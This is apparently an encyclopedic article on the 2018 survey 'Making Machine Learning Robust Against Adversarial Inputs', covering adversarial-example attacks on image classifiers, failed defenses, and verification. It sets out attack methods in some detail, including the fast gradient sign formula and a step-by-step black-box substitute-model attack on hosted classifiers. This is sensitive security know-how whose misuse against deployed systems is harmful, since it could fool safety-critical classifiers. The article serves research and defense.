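# "Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs" by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018)

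## The 2018 article and how a model is fooled

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* is a survey article by the computer scientists Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot. It is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake, often by changing an ordinary input so slightly that a person would not notice. The article appeared in July 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The magazine covers all of computing, so the authors explain the basics and use one running example, road sign recognition.

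Goodfellow was then a staff research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. He was already well known for inventing generative adversarial networks, a method that trains one network to produce realistic data by setting it against another. McDaniel held a chair at Pennsylvania State University, and Papernot was a doctoral student there on a Google fellowship in security.

The article opens with a box of three key insights. First, researchers have traditionally developed machine learning on the assumption that the environment is benign and no one tampers with the data. Second, there are many attacks on finished models but few strong countermeasures. Third, to end the arms race between attackers and defenders, the article proposes building tools for verification, which means proving that a model has a stated property for every input in some set. It suggests this could "eventually"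 give defenders a fundamental advantage.

Much of the text was a year old or more and came from Clever Hans, a blog that Papernot and Goodfellow started in December 2016 with the post *Breaking things is easy*. The article's passages on defenses closely follow a second post, Goodfellow and Papernot's (2017) *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, including an illustration whose labels were changed from "dog" and "cat" to "stop" and "yield". The part on testing reuses much of a third, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), nearly word for word. The article adds the road signs and the formulas for the attacks. Its newest dated references are from 2017, so it is best read as a description of the field around the middle of that year.

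### Classifiers and the assumption behind them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a class such as "stop" or "yield". Engineers choose the general form of the function, called its architecture. A training algorithm then adjusts the function's parameters, often millions of numbers, to make the loss small on a set of images with correct labels. The loss is a number measuring how wrong the output is. The engineers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test images not used in training.

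The trained model divides the space of all possible images into regions and assigns a class to each. The boundaries between these regions only approximate the true ones, because training data are finite and the optimization is imperfect. Good test accuracy shows that few test images fall where the model is wrong. It can be used to predict accuracy on future images only if those are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training images.

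That assumption often fails by accident. A classifier can lose accuracy when the photographs come from a new camera, or when they are casual phone pictures instead of carefully curated ones. An attacker makes the assumption fail on purpose, by searching for inputs the model gets wrong and sending those. A test accuracy of 99 percent on randomly drawn inputs therefore doesn't show how accurate the model will be on inputs an attacker chooses.

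Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot show two pictures of a stop sign that look identical. The first is an ordinary photograph. They added a small, precisely computed perturbation to the second, which a neural network classifies as a yield sign. In a self-driving car, this error could send the car through a junction without stopping, unless it has some fail-safe such as a map of known stop signs. The attack counts only if the input's true class stays the same. If someone paints a yield symbol over the stop sign, the right answer changes, and a model that outputs "yield" has made no mistake. For malware, the altered file must still run and do its damage.

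Christian Szegedy and colleagues first showed in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a classifier. In his notes to a June 2018 lecture, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write their paper, and adds that the field has no standard definition. He prefers one from a February 2017 OpenAI post, which is based on the attacker's intention to cause a mistake and doesn't require the change to be small.

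### What the attacker knows and wants

Any claim that a model is secure needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Papernot and Goodfellow observed in 2016 that most machine learning had a very weak threat model with no opponent.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can run a private copy and compute anything about it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, or may have only a few samples of the model's behavior. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot consider this limited access the realistic case. It helps the defender less than one would hope, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Attackers also differ in whether they can feed a file straight to the model or must put an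 object in front of its camera. Cryptographers usually limit the attacker's computing power, but this classification of attackers does not, and the authors call it preliminary.

A targeted attack has to make the model output a particular wrong class, such as "yield" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success.

All of this happens after training. Attackers can also poison the training data. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrate this with a story in which Professor Moriarty arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive a distinctive pair of boots, waits for the police to associate the boots with Holmes, and then commits a crime in an identical pair. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot mention poisoning in the 2018 article but treat it as out of scope.

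### Finding the perturbation

Write x for the original image, y for its correct class, x* for the altered image, f for the classifier and J for its loss. The attacker can pose the problem in two ways:

- Smallest change: minimize ‖x* − x‖ subject to f(x*) = t, where t is the target class. For an untargeted attack the condition is f(x*) ≠ y.
- Largest loss: maximize J(x*, y) subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed budget.

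The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and the images within the budget make up a norm ball around x. The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker can make. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels have changed and ignores by how much, so an attacker with a budget of three can turn three pixels pure white. The max norm, also written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker with a small budget can change every pixel, but only slightly.

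Neither problem has a practical exact solution for a neural network, because the loss is a complicated function with many peaks and valleys. But the attacker only needs a point across the border, and can reliably find one by following the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes.

The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Call the perturbation δ and the gradient of the loss at the original image g. Close to x the loss is roughly linear:

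J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term involves just one pixel, so the attacker can maximize each separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Hence

x* = x + ε · sign(gradient of J at x)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

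The article mistakenly states that the method holds the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation constant. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derive it under the max norm, and only that norm fits the formula. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the method doesn't limit that count because it changes every pixel whose gradient is not zero.

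Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and let it change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily, but one of their neural networks misclassified 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

The other two attacks in the article use more computation to make the perturbation less conspicuous. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm, to search over many steps for a small perturbation. Given enough time, this search almost always succeeds, even against a defended model. The saliency-map attack ranks pixels by how strongly each one moves the output toward the target class and changes them in that order until the label changes, so it alters few pixels but may alter those a lot.

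### A worked example

A model far simpler than a neural network could score a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each of its 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive score would mean "stop" and a negative one "yield". In this example, a certain stop sign scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three of the 256 shades in an ordinary image file.

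The attacker raises every pixel with a negative weight and lowers every pixel with a positive one. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Ten thousand changes reduce it by 1, to −0.4, so the output is "yield".

If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, the contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel. A sum of n random +1s and −1s has a typical size of √n, so the score typically moves by 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 and the model still labels the image a stop sign. Flipping the label by luck would take a sum sixty standard deviations from its average. The two perturbations are equally large by any of the usual norms and differ only in direction. The right direction moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one, a factor of 100 here and of 1,000 for an image with a million pixels.

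A model can classify images correctly despite camera noise and still be fooled by an attacker whose changes to the image are the same size. Training on random noise does not help much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on images in which they had randomly shifted each pixel up or down by the maximum amount allowed to the attacker, and their attack still fooled it 86.2 percent of the time.

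### Why adversarial examples exist

The 2018 article attributes the model's mistakes to "unreasonably linear extrapolation", which the worked example illustrates. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of the weights, however far the input is from the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that common deep networks, though not linear, are close to it because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Before that, researchers had usually suspected that networks were too non-linear.

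Researchers had decent evidence that deep networks can be fooled because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. An attack derived from a straight-line approximation works on these networks. When the researchers moved an image further along the attack direction, the class scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers filled long stretches of the path instead of isolated pockets. They also tried a quite different type of network, whose response fades with distance from a stored center. It still got 55.4 percent of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent. Such networks generalize poorly, however, and deeper versions were hard to train.

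*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as "currently generally accepted", but offered a rival. Linearity and a large number of inputs make the attack possible, but they do not explain why training produces weights that ordinary images match so weakly. In the worked example, a shift of 1 matters only because the stop sign scored 0.6. If half the weights were positive, an image that matched them perfectly, white where they are positive and black where they are negative, would score about 50, and a shift of 1 would make little difference.

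A direct test also went against the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts exactly how many linear pieces a network's output passes through along a given line. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account, which seems right for the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear around each image. The result doesn't rule out a looser version, in which the network is only nearly linear, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight.

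Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the data instead. They define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image to lower it as much as the permitted perturbations allow. Some features are useful but not robust. They predict the class of ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation reverses the prediction. Because training rewards only accuracy, a model will learn these features along with more robust ones, such as ears and tails.

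For their main experiment, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, chose a wrong class at random for each image, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class. Then they changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harsher version, a fixed rule determined the wrong class from the true one, so everything a person can recognize in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7 percent. The perturbations must have contained patterns that are also associated with those classes in ordinary photographs.

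Extrapolation alone doesn't easily explain this, since another model could learn nothing useful from one that merely extrapolated badly. But the two accounts are compatible. Suppose that each of the 10,000 pixels in the worked example has a very weak correlation with the class. The weighted sum then predicts the class well on ordinary images, but a shift of 0.01 per pixel changes the prediction. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Their account explains why training would settle on such weights, and the linear account explains how small changes to many pixels add up to a successful attack.

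Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that there could be other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found one in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the relabelling experiment, getting 62.0 and 33.4 percent, and then measured how many adversarial examples work through features of the data. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changes the output of those four has probably altered something that any such network learns from the data. If it barely affects them, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. With a budget of 3/255 per pixel, about 40 percent of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely changed the output of the other four, compared with 0.2 percent at 8/255. If one accepts transfer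 as the test of what a feature is, quirks matter for the smallest perturbations and features dominate as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds. They also found the bugs in sharply curved parts of the loss surface, which resembles the suspicion that networks are "too non-linear", an idea the 2014 paper set out to refute.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation, based on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent different features would then have to overlap, so activating one feature would slightly activate others. This spillover is small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at a time. But an attacker can slightly activate many features whose spillover adds up on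 the same target, just as small pixel changes add up in the worked example.

In small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis could increase or decrease superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose and fell with it. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a real network, so for ResNet18, an image classifier, they could show only that this training reduced superposition, and they had to measure that indirectly. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine this account with the one about features. Elimadi gave a similar toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training against attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But the strong features were thirty times the size of the weak ones, so a perturbation of fixed length was bound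 to swamp the weak ones first, and the result is little evidence about photographs.

The cause of adversarial examples is not settled. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the mechanism, and Elimadi still called the question open in August 2026. In March 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposed another explanation, that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has vastly more dimensions than the set people would assign to it. The relabelling experiment looks the most solid of all these findings, since it used real photographs and a second team has reproduced it. It rules out linear extrapolation as a complete explanation. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot had themselves warned that if someone did fix the extrapolation, another "equally vexing" kind of vulnerability might take its place.

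## The defenses, and why most of them failed

Defenders tried many approaches because nobody could confidently identify the cause of adversarial examples and remove it. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* sorts these attempts into three classes: changes to training, checks on the input, and changes to the model's architecture. It focuses mostly on the first class and describes two methods in it.

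### Two ways to train a defense

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. In each round, the defender perturbs some ordinary images to raise the current model's loss, then trains the model to give them their original labels. For example, a stop sign altered so that the model classifies it as "yield" is still labeled "stop". Training changes the model, so the defender computes new perturbations for the next round. Szegedy and colleagues had the idea in 2013, but their search was too slow to repeat throughout training. The fast gradient sign method made it practical because it needs only one step.

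Defensive distillation trains two models in sequence. The first learns from hard labels, which put 100 percent probability on a single class, such as "stop". Once trained, it outputs probabilities for each class, perhaps 95 percent "stop" and 5 percent "yield". The second model learns from these soft labels instead of the hard ones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to make a small model imitate a large one, but here both models can be the same size. Defensive distillation aims to make the second model's output change more gradually as the image changes.

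Both methods resist the fast gradient sign method, and distillation also resists the saliency-map attack. The 2018 article reports that both fail against slower attacks that take many steps, and against black-box attacks. The second failure is odd because an attacker who cannot see inside the model should not do better than one who can.

### Hiding the gradient

The explanation is gradient masking, which Goodfellow and Papernot illustrated in 2017 with a thought experiment. For a given picture, a model outputs 99.9 percent "airplane" and 0.1 percent "cat". A tiny change to the picture changes these numbers slightly, so an attacker can use the gradient to find changes that make "cat" more likely. The defender then sets the same model to output only its top class. After a tiny change the output is still "airplane", so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still mistakes the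 same images for cats, so the defender has hidden its mistakes without correcting them.

The attacker can get a gradient elsewhere, by building a substitute model:

1. Send a few real images to the target model and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a substitute on those images and labels.
3. Shift each image a small step in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its label. Ask the target to label the shifted images, add them to the training set, and train the substitute again. Repeat until the two models mostly agree.
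4. Attack the substitute with full knowledge of its parameters, and send the resulting images to the target.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, started with 100 handwritten digits. Step 3 doubles the collection each time, so ten rounds would have taken 102,400 queries. They used 3,600 by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds, and their substitute still agreed with a neural network on about 83 percent of test digits. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94 percent.

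Step 4 depends on transfer, and the 2018 article includes a table of transfer rates from the same experiments. The researchers made adversarial digits to fool a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43 percent of them and a decision tree 87.42 percent. A majority vote of five different kinds of model still got 44.14 percent wrong. The neural network was the hardest to fool by transfer, with error rates between 0.82 and 38.27 percent depending on which model the digits were made to fool.

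So transfer is common but uneven. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Attackers can succeed more often by making inputs that fool several substitute models at once. In a 2016 experiment, images made to fool four well-known image classifiers at once reduced the accuracy of a fifth classifier, which the attackers had not used, to between 0 and 6 percent.

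Goodfellow and Papernot found that adversarial training and defensive distillation both accidentally mask gradients. Adversarial examples made on another model often fooled the defended model even when direct attacks failed. They took this as a sign that the training had mostly flattened the model around the training images, without making it classify many more points correctly. An attacker can also get past the flat region without using another model, by taking one step in a random direction and then following the gradient.

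### The defender moves first

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, his June 2018 notes for a workshop lecture, attributed the difficulty to who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on those attacks or filter them out, and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished defense and design an attack around it. Goodfellow called this second game "extremely difficult" and the main reason the problem was unsolved. Anyone who releases a model has to face this kind of attacker, known as an adaptive attacker.

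The same lecture presented adversarial logit pairing as the state of the art. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Goodfellow, adds a penalty to adversarial training. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the penalty grows with the difference between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the three reported 27.9 percent accuracy against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16/255 and aims for a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5 percent for the earlier form of adversarial training.

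A month after Goodfellow had written up the lecture, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6 percent, making it output their chosen wrong class 98.6 percent of the time. They used an existing technique with more gradient steps. The original evaluation had allowed the attacker 20 steps; raising that to 100 cut accuracy significantly, and they ran up to 1,000. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier near some images, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. The researchers who proposed the defense accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

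Goodfellow's lecture also gave a sensible way to decide whether a defense is worth the clean accuracy it loses, meaning accuracy on ordinary images. He calculated that logit pairing would beat an undefended model if at least 7.1 percent of inputs were adversarial. He warned that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because a smarter attack could lower it. Engstrom and colleagues found that this was true of the released model, which scored roughly zero under the full attack, as did an undefended network. A defense that does no better under attack can't make up for its lost clean accuracy, however many inputs are adversarial.

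### Twenty-two defenses re-examined

The 2018 article discusses its other two classes of defense briefly and with some skepticism. The first checks whether an image is physically plausible, since a real camera never produces certain extreme contrasts between neighboring pixels, or processes the image to remove a perturbation. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot doubted that such checks give broad protection and suspected that they may only make attacks harder. The second class changes the model's architecture. They noted that highly nonlinear models resist attacks better but are hard to train and less accurate on ordinary inputs, and they left better designs to future work. Other researchers were already trying both approaches, and two large re-examinations tested the results.

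Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each defense under the threat model used in its original paper. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly, reducing its accuracy to 55 percent. The other two defenses were versions of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

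Several of the broken defenses processed the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. Compression rounds numbers off, so it has no useful gradient, but a compressed image looks much like the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore compressed the image, computed the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and applied it to the original as if compression had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps. When a defense changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The researchers who proposed one such defense had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible".

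Thermometer encoding was designed to disrupt the linear behavior thought to cause adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and an attacker can no longer change the network's input smoothly. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model had learned to resist only weak attacks.

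By 2020 evaluation had improved a lot. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To see whether the newer defenses were any better, they picked thirteen from three top conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea. They reported on every defense they had picked, and they circumvented all thirteen. In most cases their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, so the defense had added no robustness.

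One of the thirteen defenses changed the network's architecture to "k-winners-take-all", which keeps only the largest values after each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which values survive, and the loss jumps so much that its gradient is useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations per step. Another defense tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the class scores changed. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4 percent, but the attackers reduced it to zero by making images whose class scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class.

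| Defense | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy after re-examination | Re-examined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Image processing, strongest versions | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
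| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The rows use different datasets and budgets, so only figures in the same row can be compared. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses, but they did not choose them at random, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field. Still, expert reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers, and nearly all the authors had tried to break their own defenses. No single attack would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit its defense.

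### Training on a stronger attack

The 2018 article treats adversarial training as another case of gradient masking. That is fair for training on one-step attacks, at least when the attack can change each pixel by a large amount. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on the fast gradient sign method. Accuracy under a strong attack was 74.72 percent with a limit of 2/255 per pixel and 61.58 percent with a limit of 4/255. With a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 84.89 percent on ordinary images and exactly 0 percent under attack.

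The verdict does not fit a method from June 2017 that the article never mentions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation and J for the loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation in the norm ball that causes the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep that loss low. If the highest loss around an image is small enough, no perturbation in the ball can fool the model on that image.

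This holds only if one can find the worst case. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, which would reach the worst case if the loss were linear. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, takes many small steps of the same kind, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. To check for worse cases, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better.

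Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attack, and their MNIST model more than 89 percent. They published both models and invited people to break them. Athalye and colleagues, who had just broken most of the other defenses they tested, measured 47 percent on CIFAR-10. That is poor accuracy for a classifier, but they found no sign that gradient masking had inflated it.

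Training under the max norm was also confined to the norm ball. It covers small changes to every pixel but gives no assurance about large changes to a few. Goodfellow noted in his lecture that attackers could break the MNIST model by measuring the perturbation with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. He had hoped that something simple would solve the problem inside the ball and also work outside it. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the quantity being measured, and they did not carry over. The problem persisted in 2026, when *Auto-ART* tested ten max-norm models, ranging from a weak baseline to a strong defense, under three norms and found worst-case failures that the usual single-norm score does not show.

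### What robustness costs

Researchers now compare defenses on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026. A fixed test makes it harder for researchers to make their own defense look strong by attacking it weakly. But if Tramèr and colleagues are right that each defense needs its own attack, AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive attacker, so its scores are best read as upper bounds on robustness.

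Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classifies 93.6 percent of unmodified images correctly, and 75.28 percent when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The second figure is a big improvement on 46 percent, but the model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. It also makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unmodified images as the best undefended model, which classifies 99.5 percent of them correctly.

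Some of that gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best undefended models use better architectures. On average, the CIFAR-10 models in this category have clean accuracy 12.0 points below the best undefended model and 7.6 points below an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. Results are worse on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The most robust model there classifies 75.13 percent of ordinary images correctly and 44.78 percent under attack, while the best undefended model classifies 96.08 percent of ordinary images correctly.

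The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. Later work has reduced the compute needed for training and introduced add-ons for small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) stabilized a fast form of adversarial training that had collapsed in about half of its runs, and reached 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with a small network. A multi-step method that used several times as much compute still did better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) added 4.99 points to the robust accuracy of the same type of network, but again lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

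Goodfellow's break-even calculation also applies to the leading CIFAR-10 model. Suppose that all mistakes are equally harmful and that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. The defended model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images and 75.28 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall when attacks make up more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3 percent, of the inputs. An operator who expects fewer attacks than that would do better with no defense, unless the mistakes an attacker chooses are more harmful than ordinary ones.

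## Why the authors asked for proof as well as tests

The 75.28 percent in that calculation came from a test, so a stronger attack could lower it. The central argument of the 2018 article is that no amount of testing removes this doubt. An engineer who finds n inputs that make the model fail can conclude that there are at least n such inputs, but security requires reasonable confidence that there are at most n. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot therefore called for verification. Goodfellow and Papernot had made the same point about testing in June 2017, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that it "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

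### The gap between an attack and a proof

Suppose an engineer attacks a model on 10,000 pictures, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, and the model gets 3,000 of them wrong. Its robust accuracy on these pictures is then at most 70 percent. A verifier proves that no permitted change can fool the model on 4,500 of the others, so robust accuracy is at least 45 percent. The remaining 2,500 pictures are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them. A better attack or a better verifier could settle some of these and narrow the range. Without the verifier, the engineer would know only that robust accuracy is at most 70 percent, not how much lower it might be.

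Nobody can test every permitted change to an image. If each pixel of a 10,000-pixel grey image may stay the same or move one shade up or down, the attacker has 3^10,000 images to choose from, a number with 4,772 digits. Random samples are a poor substitute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. An attack that searches for failures is a much better test, but it may find nothing because the search was poor.

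### CleverHans and the 2019 guide

To make bad searches for adversarial examples less common, Papernot and Goodfellow created CleverHans, a software library with reference implementations of standard attacks and defenses. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists 26 contributors, including Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot. With the shared library, researchers no longer had to wonder whether a defense had scored well only because the attack was badly programmed, and they could compare results from different papers.

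According to the June 2017 post, a good score against one of the library's attacks "conclusively shows" that a defense is strong. The 2018 article reuses the post's paragraph but claims only that the defense overcomes that standard implementation of the attack, and adds that such testing does not replace verification. This weaker claim is right, but in his lecture notes of June 2018 Goodfellow still told readers they could "be sure" their model was robust to the best known attacks by benchmarking with the library. A month later, an existing attack defeated the adversarial logit pairing defense.

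By February 2019 Goodfellow and Papernot, with Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and others, had written the evaluation guide that contains the one-in-a-billion example. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defense works only if no attack can bypass it. They write that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, even if the attacks are state of the art, because people tuned those attacks against earlier defenses. They want researchers to state a threat model precisely enough that an experiment could refute the claim of robustness, and then to try as hard as they can to refute it themselves.

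The guide also limits what a defender may keep secret. As with an encryption key, the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each input meets this standard, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can work it out by subtraction.

This advice made tests better without making them conclusive, as the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 showed.

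### What the first verifiers proved

A verifier tries to determine whether a network assigns the same class to every point in a neighborhood of an input x. The 2018 article credits Xiaowei Huang and colleagues with the first such system. The June 2017 post had credited Pulina and Tacchella with the first, a 2010 system that handled only networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units.

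Huang and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Their verifier worked on ImageNet classifiers, but it relied on strong assumptions, such as that only some of the network's units matter for a given image. An attacker who manipulates a unit the verifier ignored could still succeed, so the result is not an absolute guarantee.

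Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids such assumptions by specializing in networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed on one side of zero, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region gets the wrong class. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore leaves the units undecided and splits one into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Any solution it finds is an adversarial example, and if every case is impossible, the region contains none.

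Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot objected that these proofs cover too little. Each one applies only to the neighborhood of an input the defender already has, and nobody can list in advance every stop sign a car will meet. The defender also has to choose the neighborhood by guessing what attackers will do. Even if a defender proves that a max-norm ball around a picture contains no adversarial examples, an attacker may find a change that lies far outside the ball but leaves the sign a stop sign. In his lecture, Goodfellow noted that this limitation applied to every certified defense of the time, and he illustrated it with a real stop sign that researchers had altered with stickers.

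### The no-free-lunch question

Verification is useful only if there are robust models to verify. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot consider whether such models can exist, starting from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all classification algorithms are equally accurate on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because that average includes datasets in which a tiny change to an image really does change its class. Those datasets can be excluded if the attacker makes only changes that should not affect the class. Goodfellow and his coauthors leave open whether a similar theorem holds for the remaining datasets. If it does, attackers may have a permanent advantage, and if it doesn't, defenders might have one for many kinds of problem.

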